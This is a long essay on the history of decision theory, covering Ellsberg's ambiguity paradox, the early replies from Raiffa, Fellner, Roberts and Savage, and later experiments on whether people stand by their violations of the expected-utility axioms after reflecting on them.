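In Ellsberg's example, $100 has a utility of 6 and nothing has a utility of 0. The person's best estimate is that the three colors are equally likely, but any division of the 60 balls seems reasonable. On the best estimate, "red or yellow" has an expected utility of 6 × 2/3 = 4. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, and the figure is 6 × 1/3 = 2. If ρ is 1/4, the index is therefore 1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × 2 = 2.5. The other bets work in the same way:

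| Bet | Best estimate | Worst case | Index if ρ = 1/4 | Index if ρ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The index is 2ρ for "black" and 2 + 2ρ for "red or yellow", so anyone with this best estimate and a ρ below 1 makes the common choices. If ρ is 1, the rule is the same as expected utility and the person is indifferent between the two bets in each pair.

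With ρ at 1/4, the person acts as if black had a probability of 1/12 when betting on "black" and 7/12 when betting on "red or yellow". Black gets much more weight when it loses the bet than when it wins, so no single set of probabilities fits both bets. Ellsberg called this conservatism, not pessimism, because the person doesn't expect the worst. He chose 1/4 only for illustration, and it implies extreme caution. In the two-urn problem, a person with this value who thought any mixture in the unknown urn reasonable would rather bet on red from an urn known to hold only 13 red balls in 100 than on red from the unknown urn.

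Ellsberg imagined a supporter of Savage objecting that this person counts the worst possibilities twice, since they have already affected the best estimate. The person replies that he knows how little the estimate is based on. He would rely on it in a bet for pennies, but when the stakes are high he also wants to know how much he might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg pointed out that the rule does not produce circular preferences, and he saw no obvious reason why people who use it should do worse in the long run. This gives his critics some reason to explain why they would, but it is not evidence that such people do as well, and he admitted that their reasoning was not "uniquely compelling". He also noted that the rule favors familiar policies over new ones, "even perhaps at high risk", because people are more confident about the odds of what they already do.

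Later writers usually call the common preference for known probabilities ambiguity aversion, but Ellsberg didn't think it was the only reasonable response. Some people prefer the unknown urn because they look at how well it might turn out on a reasonable view of the odds. Fifty years later, Ellsberg wrote that he had considered their choices no less reasonable than the majority's. The rule in his article cannot produce those choices from the same best estimate of the odds, because it gives extra weight only to the worst case.

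### What the thesis changed

Ellsberg submitted his thesis, *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, to Harvard in April 1962. Many people have assumed that the article was a summary of it, but Zappia points out that he wrote most of the thesis after the article. It contains a more general rule, which draws on the work of the economist Leonid Hurwicz:

ρ × est + (1 − ρ) × [α × max + (1 − α) × min].

Here max is the option's highest expected utility on any reasonable distribution, and α measures the person's optimism. For the three-color urn, with the same best estimate and ρ below 1, an α below 1/2 produces the common choices and an α above 1/2 the opposite ones. If ρ is 1/4 and α is 3/4, for instance, "black" scores 2.75 against 2 for "red", and "red or yellow" scores 4.75 against 4 for "black or yellow". The rule covers both groups only because it has a second adjustable number, α, and Ellsberg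 gave no method for setting α or ρ in advance.

In his thesis, Ellsberg also answered the argument that a bookmaker could exploit people whose bets don't reveal definite probabilities. De Finetti had assumed that the most a person would pay for a $1 bet on an event and the most they would pay for a $1 bet against it add up to exactly $1. Ellsberg used a result by the statistician Cedric Smith to show that the two prices don't have to add up to $1. Suppose a man will pay at most 40 cents for a $1 bet on red from the unknown urn, and the same for a $1 bet on black. A bookmaker who sells him both bets receives 80 cents and has to pay out a dollar. The bookmaker could be sure of a profit only if the man's two prices added up to more than a dollar.

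Ellsberg also changed his mind about known probabilities. In 1961 he still called Savage's axioms "unquestionably appropriate" for someone willing to rely on one definite set of probabilities. He had not read Allais's article when he finished his own, although he almost certainly knew Allais's example from Savage's book. Allais sent him the article in late 1961 or early 1962. In the thesis, Ellsberg wrote that he would once have expected to accept the axioms wherever the probabilities were definite, and added, "Now I am not so sure." He had come to think the choices Allais defended could be reasonable too.

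His own rule forbids those choices. If the probabilities are known, only one distribution is reasonable, so est, max and min all equal the option's expected utility, and so does the index, whatever the values of ρ and α. Anyone who follows the rule must therefore rank Allais's lotteries by expected utility, and cannot choose both p₁ and q₂. Ellsberg seems to have noticed the problem, but he never solved it. He defended the thesis in May 1962 and then worked full time as a military analyst. His only later academic article was a short reply to a critic in 1963, and the thesis was not published until 2001.

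## 1961 to 1963: the first replies to Ellsberg from Raiffa, Fellner, Roberts and Savage

Raiffa, whose comment appeared in the same journal issue as Ellsberg's article, agreed with Ellsberg about how people choose. He had tried the three-color urn on his business and statistics students at Harvard. Most of them preferred "red" to "black" and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", and many were reluctant to change their answers when he told them they were violating the sure-thing principle. Ellsberg reported that Raiffa had also felt tempted to choose this way. But Raiffa thought the choices were mistaken, and he had an argument that he found persuaded students.

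### Raiffa's coin toss

Raiffa asked anyone who had made the common choices to compare two options. In both, the toss of a fair coin decides which bet the person holds on the three-color urn:

| Option | Coin | Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Heads | Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| A | Tails | Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| B | Heads | Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
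| B | Tails | Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |

If the coin lands heads, option A gives the person "red" and option B gives "black", and this person prefers "red". If it lands tails, A gives "black or yellow" and B gives "red or yellow", and the person prefers "black or yellow". So it seems they should prefer A.

But if the ball is red, option A pays on heads and B pays on tails, so each gives an even chance of $100. Each also gives an even chance if the ball is black or yellow, though the winning side of the coin may differ. The two options therefore offer the same chance whatever the urn contains, and there is no reason to prefer A. Raiffa wrote "Something must give!" and invited readers to give up their original choices.

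In *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision* (2001), the published version of his 1962 thesis, Ellsberg agreed that A and B are equally good but kept his original choices. He rejected the step from preferring each of A's bets to preferring A. Raiffa had justified that step "by strict dominance", but one option normally dominates another only if it does at least as well in every possible case, which here means every combination of coin face and ball. If the ball is red, A pays $100 and B pays nothing on heads, and the reverse on tails, so neither option dominates.

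A dominates B only if Raiffa counts the bets themselves as results. Savage had used this stronger form of dominance to persuade Samuelson in 1950, and it leads directly to the independence axiom. People who reject the sure-thing principle for ambiguous bets have no reason to accept it here. Ellsberg admitted that the principle is plausible and that, before he thought about examples like these, he would have expected to accept it.

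Raiffa had been less sure of a related principle in *Games and Decisions*, the 1957 textbook he wrote with the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce. The principle, due to the statistician Herman Rubin, applies when someone's choice may or may not affect their payoff. It says they should choose whatever would be best if the choice did affect it. Luce and Raiffa called this "perfectly reasonable" but spent two pages on objections to it. When their full list of axioms turned out to be inconsistent, they named it as one they might have to drop. In 1961 Raiffa described the corresponding step in his argument as "certainly not the weak link".

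His argument also requires people to regard the coin as exactly fair and unconnected with the ball, and to treat an even chance that holds whatever the ball's color as an ordinary even chance. Ellsberg granted all of this, but someone who didn't could strictly prefer A to B and keep the original choices without contradiction.

### Choosing a color by tossing a coin

Raiffa made a similar argument about the two-urn problem. He asked students how much they would pay to bet on a color of their choice, with a prize of $100. Most offered far more for the known urn than for the unknown one, for example $35 against $5. Raiffa then pointed out that they could toss a coin to choose the color. The coin has an even chance of matching the ball, whatever the ball's color, so a bet on the unknown urn with a free choice of color is worth at least as much as a bet on the known urn. He reported that the students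 eventually offered the same for both.

This change of mind looks like a victory for Savage's axioms, but Ellsberg's rule gives the same advice. In an example from his thesis, $100 has a utility of 10, $40 has a utility of 5 and nothing has a utility of 0. The person's best estimate is that half the balls in the unknown urn are red, but any proportion from a quarter to three quarters seems reasonable. Their confidence in the best estimate, ρ, is 1/2. The values are then

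bet on red only: 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 2.5 = 3.75

color chosen by coin: 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 5 = 5.

The bet on black is also worth 3.75. If a coin chooses the color, the chance of winning is one half whatever the mixture of balls, so the worst case is no worse than the best estimate. This person would pay $40 to have a coin choose the color, but less for a bet on either color alone. That violates the independence axiom, which implies that a random choice between two equally good bets is as good as either bet.

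Raiffa's students may therefore have learned to use a coin without accepting Savage's axioms. Testing this would require offering them a bet on red alone, where a coin doesn't help. Ellsberg guessed that many would go back to offering about $5. Raiffa had not tried this, and in Ellsberg's version of the problem people never had a free choice of both urn and color. Still, $5 for a free choice of color is far too low under both Ellsberg's rule and Savage's, so Raiffa had found a real mistake.

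The statistician John Pratt privately raised a harder problem with Ellsberg. Suppose a woman must choose an urn before a coin toss decides whether she bets on red or black. Either urn gives her an even chance of winning, so she should be indifferent. She picks the unknown urn, and the toss assigns her red. If she now prefers a bet on red from the known urn, she will pay a dollar to switch. She would do the same if the toss had assigned her black, so she could have saved the dollar by picking the known urn at the start.

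Ellsberg replied that he would not pay the dollar. He imagined two envelopes, one containing a bet on red from the unknown urn and the other a bet on black. A person might pay only $30 for an envelope if they don't know how it was selected, but $40 if a fair coin selected it. If they then open the $40 envelope and find the bet on red, they need not pay even ten cents to exchange it for a bet on the known urn. Ellsberg said he could predict almost exactly what share of a long series of coin-selected bets he would win, and would back that prediction at long odds, but he would make no such prediction about a series of ambiguous bets selected in some unknown way.

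This answer is consistent, but it has a strange consequence. Two people could hold identical tickets on red from the same urn and value them differently because a coin toss had selected one of them, even though the toss can no longer affect either's chance of winning. Anyone who agrees that the coin makes the urns equally good, but still prefers the known urn for single bets, has to accept either this consequence or the risk of paying Pratt's dollar.

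Ellsberg found some support for his attitude in the practice of statisticians, who often select samples at random. Expected utility theory gives an investigator no direct reason to do this, because a random mixture can't be better than the best sample it might select. Savage wrote that "Bayesian statistics has no formal reason to recommend randomization at all." He thought random selection might protect investigators from their own unconscious biases and make their results more useful to others. Ellsberg accepted these reasons but suspected that some statisticians were also trying to avoid ambiguity. Savage's reasons alone may explain the practice.

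Raiffa noticed that when uncertainties were "cloudy or fuzzy", his subjects often stopped thinking carefully about the problem. According to Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Raiffa concluded that people needed to learn how to deal with uncertainty, not that the theory needed to change.

### Fellner's slanted probabilities

William Fellner, an economist at Yale, had used decks of cards to reach results much like Ellsberg's. His subjects could bet on drawing a color from a deck of guaranteed composition or from one whose composition they knew nothing about. They could choose the color for the unknown deck, and most still preferred the guaranteed deck. Because they could choose the color, Raiffa's point about tossing a coin applies more directly to Fellner's experiment than to Ellsberg's.

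Fellner thought that people have ordinary probabilities but don't always act on them. Suppose a man assigns red and black a probability of 0.5 each in the unknown deck. He might still bet on either color as if its probability were only 0.4. Fellner called these distorted decision weights slanted probabilities. They add up to 0.8 here, although the probabilities the man believes still add up to 1. Fellner expected such distortions when people considered their judgments shaky, especially about unique events, which don't belong to any standard process like repeated coin tosses.

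In Ellsberg's view, the man may have no single probability to distort, because his information leaves a range of probabilities open. Both explanations can fit the same bet. In Ellsberg's example above, the bet on red is worth 3.75 when a certain win would be worth 10, so an observer could equally say that the person had slanted a probability of 0.5 down to 0.375. Fellner's account has a further difficulty. In Savage's theory, a person's bets reveal their probabilities, but if bets reveal only slanted weights, an observer needs some other way to discover the beliefs behind them. Ellsberg thought ranges of probability described the phenomenon better. He also objected that Fellner had not encouraged his subjects to reflect on their decisions, which made the experiment a poor test of a norm.

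Fellner disagreed that a man who really believes a probability is 0.5 should be advised to act on it. He wrote that it is not irrational to develop "a reaction to uncertainty" instead of always following mathematical expectations. In May 1962 he told Savage that many people feel differently about staking their fortunes on controversial judgments than on uncontroversial ones, and that in recent experiments many very intelligent people had kept this attitude after hearing both sides of the argument. The claim that they were not entitled to it "seems arbitrary to me", he wrote. On this view, an adviser should not treat a client's reluctance to rely on a controversial judgment as an error.

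Fellner's experience contradicts Raiffa's, perhaps because their methods differed. Raiffa tried to argue his students out of their choices, whereas Fellner said he had presented both sides impartially.

### Roberts and the people who persist

In 1963 Harry Roberts, a statistician at the University of Chicago, argued in the same journal that violations of Savage's axioms result from "mistakes or misinterpretations" and would disappear if people corrected these errors. This is probably true of some violations. For example, a subject may suspect that the experimenter has rigged the urn, or may not notice that two bets pay the same on a yellow ball.

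Ellsberg replied that year that Roberts had overlooked the people Ellsberg's article was about, the deliberate violators, who did not consider their choices mistaken. Zappia explains that Ellsberg had accepted Savage's answer to Allais, that a norm can remain valid however many hasty choices violate it. Roberts's explanation of careless choices could therefore be correct without affecting Ellsberg's argument.

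Zappia (2018), in *Rationality under uncertainty*, attributes to both Savage and Ellsberg the idea that a decision is rational for someone who does not regret it after seeing it analyzed. Roberts therefore needed to show that people who kept violating the axioms had misunderstood the problem. This is hard to believe of Marschak, who had helped introduce the independence axiom and violated it cheerfully. If Roberts took persistence itself as proof of misunderstanding, no choice could count against the axioms. Ellsberg's evidence was also weak, because readers had only his report that these people had understood the problem and would keep their choices.

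### What Savage wrote in private

Savage was the most important person on Ellsberg's list of violators, and he never published a reply. In a 1970 reading guide to his book, he described the papers by Ellsberg, Fellner and Raiffa as "an important line of dissent" from his theory but did not assess them. Zappia found a fuller response in Savage's letters.

In March 1962 de Finetti asked Savage whether he had seen Ellsberg's claim that Savage had been inconsistent. Savage answered that he had read the article and discussed it thoroughly with Ellsberg, whom he considered intelligent but "quite blind about certain aspects" of the subject. He added that "there may be a grain of truth in what he is trying to ..." and admitted that he found it hard to clear his own head. He did not deny having violated his own axioms. Zappia takes this as a sign that Ellsberg's example troubled Savage more than Allais's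 had. That is plausible, but the lack of a denial in one letter is weak evidence of what Savage thought.

That May, Ellsberg sent Savage his thesis, calling it "a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind", but it did not persuade him. Savage had already told Fellner that, for his own normative purpose, Ellsberg's ideas were not a step forward. He was then trying to persuade statisticians to start every analysis from definite probabilities, and Zappia suggests his case would have suffered if he had admitted that these might sometimes be vague. Savage asked Fellner to accept that the theory at least deserved to be explored as "a sort of first approximation".

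Savage explained himself most directly in June 1963, when he answered Fellner's letter of a year earlier, in which Fellner had called the norm arbitrary. Savage wrote that his assumptions were "certainly unsatisfactory to me in certain ways", but were still almost the best he could propose. He said he used more realistic assumptions in practice, but did not know how to build a mathematical theory on them. When Fellner named the sure-thing principle as the arbitrary assumption, Savage asked whether the theory could be improved mathematically or only by informal comments. He added that he hoped he "would not be blind to a better system should one come along".

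Savage also had doubts about definite probabilities in general. In a letter to de Finetti in September 1961, he gave the likelihood of total war in the near future as an example of something he could judge only very imprecisely. He and de Finetti included this passage in a joint 1962 paper, which is in Italian and mentions neither Ellsberg nor Fellner. Savage was not convinced that giving an upper and a lower probability, the obvious remedy, would help. He thought this "at least" doubled the vagueness, presumably because a person who cannot settle on one exact number now has to settle on two. But in 1964 he told de Finetti that it was "somewhat exaggerated" to claim, as they had, that anyone who doesn't act on definite probabilities risks unnecessary loss.

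De Finetti wrote to Ellsberg in August 1962 that he essentially agreed with Raiffa. He did not regard maximizing expected utility as "a moral law" and could see many reasons why people might not follow it, but he would call another rule rational only if someone disproved the existing theory mathematically.

Savage's reason for keeping the theory is a good one as long as nobody has a better theory, and neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had offered axioms to replace his. But it doesn't show that preferring the known urn is a mistake. To condemn that preference, Savage would have had to assume that an imperfect norm binds everyone until someone finds a better one. Raiffa had to assume that a preference between two ambiguous bets carries over to coin tosses that offer them as prizes, which is the principle Ellsberg rejected. Roberts had to assume that nobody who fully understands the axioms will go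 on violating them. Fellner kept only the part of the norm that concerns belief. He assumed that people have definite probabilities even when their bets don't reveal them, but he did not think people always had to act on those probabilities.

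## Since 1964: experiments that ask people to reconsider their choices

Raiffa found that his students gave up their choices when he argued with them, while Fellner found that many intelligent people did not. If expected utility theory is a norm that reflective people accept, most people who see that they violated it should want to change their choices. Experimenters began to test this in the 1960s.

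In 1964 Selwyn Becker and Fred Brownson ran the first experiment on Ellsberg's problem to use real money. They offered people urns in which the share of winning balls was known only to lie within some range. People who disliked ambiguity would pay to avoid it, and more so when the range was wider, but Becker and Brownson did not ask them to reconsider their choices.

### Interviews, written arguments and a discussion

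Kenneth MacCrimmon tried this with 38 business executives in a study published in 1968. In Mongin's account of the test of the independence axiom, each executive answered a version of Allais's two questions and then read two written answers, supposedly from earlier participants. One answer chose the riskier option both times and defended this with the independence axiom. The other made Allais's choices and appealed to the value of certainty. The executives wrote down which answer they preferred and why, then repeated the exercise with small variations. MacCrimmon then interviewed them to check that they had understood, and during the interviews their choices moved toward the axiom.

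The interviews make this result hard to interpret. Suppose an interviewer asks an executive whether he has noticed that both options pay the same in 89 cases out of 100. The interviewer may only be checking that the executive read the question properly, but the executive may conclude that an expert on decisions thinks he got it wrong. If he then changes his answer, the recorded choice does not show whether he was persuaded, embarrassed or being polite.

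In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran an experiment without the interview. Their 29 subjects chose, read an argument against their choice, and chose again. Those who had violated the axiom read an argument in Savage's style, and those who had obeyed it read one in Allais's style. Any wish to please the experimenters would therefore have pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Few people changed their choices, and in the final round 17 of the 29 chose as Allais had predicted.

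Slovic and Tversky then reversed the order with 39 other people, who rated the two arguments before making any choices. The ratings tended to favor Allais's argument, but the choices clearly followed expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky couldn't reconcile this with their first result. Perhaps people are more open to either argument before they choose, and defend their choice afterward. If so, the first experiment overstates how firmly people reject the axiom. But the second experiment doesn't vindicate the axiom either, because its subjects tended to find the argument for the axiom less convincing even though their choices obeyed it.

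Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let his subjects discuss the arguments freely with one another between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved toward expected utility theory, though a significant proportion kept Allais's choices. Holding a discussion among subjects removed the influence of an expert's authority but added pressure from other subjects.

MacCrimmon returned to the problem with Stig Larsson in 1979. Their 19 subjects made a long series of choices and then rated general rules from 0 (complete disagreement) to 10 (complete agreement). Some rules were axioms, and others were rules of thumb, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances. On common ratio problems, three subjects always followed expected utility theory, four sometimes did and twelve clearly did not. The twelve rated the certainty rule well above the axioms, so their choices matched the principles they endorsed.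 But on common consequence problems like Allais's own, even the ten subjects who always followed the theory rated its rules below the certainty rule. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that many careful, intelligent people violate some of the axioms "even upon reflection on their choices".

Differences in presentation may also explain some of the disagreement among these studies. MacCrimmon's 1968 version specified the events in which each prize would be paid, much as Savage's table of tickets does, which made the shared result easier to see. Slovic and Tversky stated only probabilities. All these samples were small, and Slovic and Tversky's subjects chose between imaginary prizes.

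### Choosing a rule before choosing a lottery

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) used a newer design in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to satisfy. The rules appeared as diagrams of colored circles, with each circle representing a lottery. Anyone who selected a rule agreed that it could be used to make a choice for them later, possibly for real money. The subjects then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, and the experimenters showed them every conflict between their choices and the rules they had selected.

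Suppose a woman selects independence as a rule for her choices. She later takes $20 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $30, but a 20 percent chance of $30 over a 25 percent chance of $20. Each option in the second pair is a one-in-four chance of getting the option with the same prize in the first pair, so to be consistent with her first choice under independence, she would have to take the 25 percent chance of $20. She then sees both choices next to the rule and can change a choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it is.

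Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, to test whether people would accept any rule an experimenter offered. The opposite of independence, for example, says that someone who prefers p to q should prefer the mixture containing q. About 85 percent of subjects selected the standard rules and about 10 percent the opposites. For independence alone, the figures were 83 and 14 percent.

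Selecting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who had selected a rule violated it in 30 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is direct evidence against the premise missing from Friedman and Savage's argument, that people rarely act against principles they accept. The test was severe, because Nielsen and Rehbeck picked questions likely to produce violations.

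The table shows what people did when they saw a conflict. The rows for independence and its opposite include results from a later online experiment with 500 people.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Opposite of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
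| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |
| Stochastic dominance, laboratory | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something but stayed inconsistent, or changed their choices and dropped the rule as well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 percent in the first row as mistakes by the subjects' own standards, which is how Savage described his preference for Gamble 4. But the case for independence is much weaker than it looks from this average. Online, people changed their choices to fit the opposite of independence exactly as often as to fit independence. There is no good reason to follow the opposite rule, so many of these people were probably confused or deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

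The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence twice as often as they dropped it (36 against 17 percent). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27 against 30 percent). People who dropped independence also took longer before their first click, 41 seconds compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. If anything, these results suggest that the more reflective subjects were less inclined to side with independence, although Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that the correlations are hard to interpret.

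### Independence is harder to defend than transitivity

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. They found only two standard rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whose violations people were reliably more willing to correct than violations of the opposite rule. Under the second rule, someone who picks p from p, q and r should also pick p when r is not available. Despite its name, this rule is unrelated to the independence axiom. The researchers then tested it on 451 new subjects and confirmed the effect, though it was smaller.

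They found no such difference for the independence axiom in either the laboratory or the online data. The laboratory result is weak evidence by itself, because only 29 conflicts involved the opposite rule, but the online samples were large. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often fail to recognize a violation when it involves mixtures of lotteries, even after someone points it out.

The figures for stochastic dominance support this explanation. Allais accepted dominance, and 90 percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects selected it, more than any other rule. Yet they left half of their violations of it uncorrected and dropped the rule in another fifth of cases. Few of them can have objected on reflection to preferring better chances of more money. If people persist this often in violating dominance, persistent violations of independence are not good evidence that they reject independence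 on reflection. Tiredness also had some effect. In a version of the experiment in which people paid a dollar to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65 percent at their last.

A test with specific arguments gave Allais more support. Researchers at the University of Osnabrück in Germany repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people, who could win real money. They displayed the prizes as numbered tickets, of which 75 in 100 paid the same whichever lottery a person chose. At first, 60 people violated the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had originally obeyed it violated it after reading Allais's argument, so the total number of violators only changed from 60 to 61.

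The direction of the violations did change. Of the people who had obeyed the principle, 31 switched to Allais's choices, while only 16 moved from Allais's choices to obeying it. The other 16 who came to obey it had started with the reverse pattern, taking the risk when they could have had certainty and playing safe when they could not. Nobody has proposed a good reason for that pattern, and most people who had shown it gave it up. After the arguments, 50 people made Allais's choices and 11 the reverse. So reflection may remove violations that have no defense but leave, or even create, those that do. But the researchers gave nobody an argument for the reverse pattern, which also helps explain why so few people ended up with it.

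### Counting the people who never accepted the rule

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had selected a rule and then violated it. They therefore did not count Ellsberg's deliberate violator, someone who rejected independence from the start, violated it and would have defended the violation.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to include such people. They removed the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They let everyone review every choice, and they used lotteries in which a violation could have a point. One pair was:

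| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| L₂ | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but L₁ gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and L₂ only 38 percent, so L₁ dominates. But someone who chooses L₁ has a 20 percent chance of getting nothing and seeing that L₂ would have paid €30. With L₂, the worst disappointment is getting €9 when L₁ would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid regret might choose L₂.

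Herweg and colleagues drew their main results from 237 people in Bonn. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing the choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still violating it. About 70 percent of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. Allais's choices break a rule called branch independence. Under this rule, if two lotteries share a result with the same probability, replacing that result in both lotteries does not change which one a person prefers. Only 40 percent of the subjects initially wanted to follow branch independence, whereas 82 percent in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory had selected a rule of the same name.

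Seventy percent probably overstates how often people reject a rule after thinking about it. A subject who never wanted the rule, violated it out of carelessness and clicked through the review without thinking would also count as an intentional violator. The lotteries were also chosen to make violations attractive, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck's abstract diagrams left out any reason to violate a rule. The gap between the two studies' results shows that people's acceptance of an axiom depends strongly on which considerations the experimenter shows them.

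Another method avoids stating any axiom. Herweg and colleagues cite work by Daniel Benjamin and others, who had people make the same choices between simple and compound lotteries in different formats, then showed them where their answers disagreed. On average, people revised their choices toward what independence requires. This is some of the better evidence for Savage's view, because nobody had told them which principle to follow.

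### Error, difficulty or preference?

In 2022 Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected 81 experiments on Allais's problem and found that the pattern of violations, which the studies above all assume to be stable, is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see lists of probabilities instead of two-stage lotteries. Allais's own questions had enormous imaginary prizes and stated only probabilities. In the Osnabrück experiment, with small real prizes, 41 percent of people violated the sure-thing principle at first, but not predominantly in Allais's direction. The same economists reviewed the evidence on common ratio problems in *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2025).

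Random error can also produce what looks like Allais's pattern. Suppose everyone in a group prefers the safer option in both halves of a common ratio problem, as expected utility theory allows, but people sometimes choose carelessly. In the first half, the options differ clearly in value, and 90 percent choose the safer one. In the second half, the probabilities are much smaller, so the options are nearly equal in value, and only 60 percent choose the safer one. If the errors are independent, 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of people will choose the safer option and then the riskier one, while only 0.1 × 0.6 = 6 percent will do the reverse. An experimenter would see a strong common ratio effect in a group whose real preferences satisfy independence.

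In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues developed a test that separates such noise from preference without assuming a particular theory of choice or of error. Applying it to new experimental data, they found systematic common ratio and common consequence effects that noise can't explain. This counts against the view that the violations are only slips. But by "true preference" they mean a stable tendency to choose in a certain way, which could come from consistently misunderstanding percentages, and a person with that kind of preference might want to change it.

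The economist Ryan Oprea argued in 2024 that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to difficulty. He asked people to value sets of boxes, some of which contained money. In one version, they would receive the contents of a box drawn at random. In the other, they would receive the average amount in the boxes for certain. In both versions, people overvalued sets with money in only a few boxes and undervalued sets with money in most of them. If people make the same errors when nothing is uncertain, it is hard to defend those errors as reasonable caution.

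Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and other critics replied that many of Oprea's participants had failed comprehension questions about the task, and that those who passed did not treat the two versions alike. Confused people may have valued the riskless boxes as if they were lotteries. Oprea's tasks also did not include Allais's pair of choices. Difficulty may well explain part of the pattern in Allais's problem, but it does not explain why people who had obeyed the sure-thing principle abandoned it after reading an argument against it.

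### Reflection on Ellsberg's urns

There is less evidence on whether people stand by Ellsberg's choices. Ellsberg's 1961 rule becomes expected utility once the probabilities are known, so people who follow it should violate Savage's axioms less as they learn what is in the urn. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment in which people bet repeatedly on an urn with an unknown mix of colors. One group saw the color of the ball after each bet, while the other could only think about the bets. Violations decreased in the group that could only think, but not in the group that saw the colors.

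The second result favors Savage and Raiffa, since thought alone brought people closer to the axiom. The first is a problem for Ellsberg's explanation, because if the violations persist as the probabilities become clearer, vague probabilities can't be their only cause. People may be violating the sure-thing principle for the reasons Allais gave, or because they have trouble thinking about one possibility at a time. In the three-color problem, for example, a man might prefer to bet on red if someone told him the ball was not yellow, and give the same answer for both pairs of bets. Without being told, he may never consider that case separately. His two choices would then conflict even though he had no objection to the principle.

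Ellsberg's pattern is also less consistent than his reports suggest. Voorhoeve and his coauthors varied the known chance of drawing a red ball to find when people became indifferent between a known bet and an ambiguous one. They had expected ambiguity aversion, but a rule that treats the unknown colors as equally likely predicted the choices substantially better than the alternatives.

### Can an experiment settle what people ought to do?

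The Israeli economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed in 2010 that researchers ask people whether they still consider their choices rational after seeing which axioms those choices break. Herweg and colleagues point out that this makes rationality subjective, so the same choice can be rational for one person and not for another. On this view, experiments can show directly whether the axioms are a norm for a given person, provided the person has understood them.

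Anyone who thinks a norm holds whether or not people accept it, as the rules of arithmetic do, will want more than this. But Savage had recommended his axioms as principles that nobody would want to violate deliberately. That is a claim about people, and a few who understand the axioms and still reject them are enough to refute it. An argument that violators will lose money does not depend on agreement, so people who are content to violate the axioms do not refute it, however many there are.

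The experiments are a less reliable guide to how many people fall into each group, because someone who changes a choice may be deferring to the experimenter and someone who keeps one may not have understood the explanation. Mongin proposes giving most weight to the answers of people who pass a test of rationality. Subjects would make choices, rate general rules and then face a new set of choices, and researchers would count as rational those whose final choices agreed with the rules they had endorsed. Using new problems in the last round makes it harder to pass by repeating earlier answers. Vincent Eli tried a similar approach in a 2017 doctoral thesis. Among the subjects he classified as rational, more endorsed a rule that favors certainty than endorsed expected utility, although Mongin thinks the result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

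## 1979 to the 1990s: prospect theory and the division into normative, descriptive and prescriptive

Most researchers who cited Allais after 1979 wanted to know what people choose and why, not whether they would stand by his choices on reflection. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) offered a new description of choice under risk but kept expected utility theory as the standard of rational choice. Over the next decade, Tversky and others openly defended this division between descriptive and normative theory, and many behavioral economists still work within it.

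### Allais's problem as evidence about behavior

Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with smaller prizes. The prizes were in Israeli pounds, and a typical Israeli family then earned about 3,000 a month.

| Option | 2,500 | 2,400 | Nothing | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 66% | 1% | 18% |
| B | – | 100% | – | 82% |
| C | 33% | – | 67% | 83% |
| D | – | 34% | 66% | 17% |

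People chose between A and B and then between C and D. Taking a 66 percent chance of 2,400 away from both A and B turns them into C and D, so independence requires anyone who prefers B to A to prefer D to C. Yet 61 percent chose B and C. The prizes were imaginary, but none was a fortune, so the pattern does not depend on the life-changing sums in Allais's original problem.

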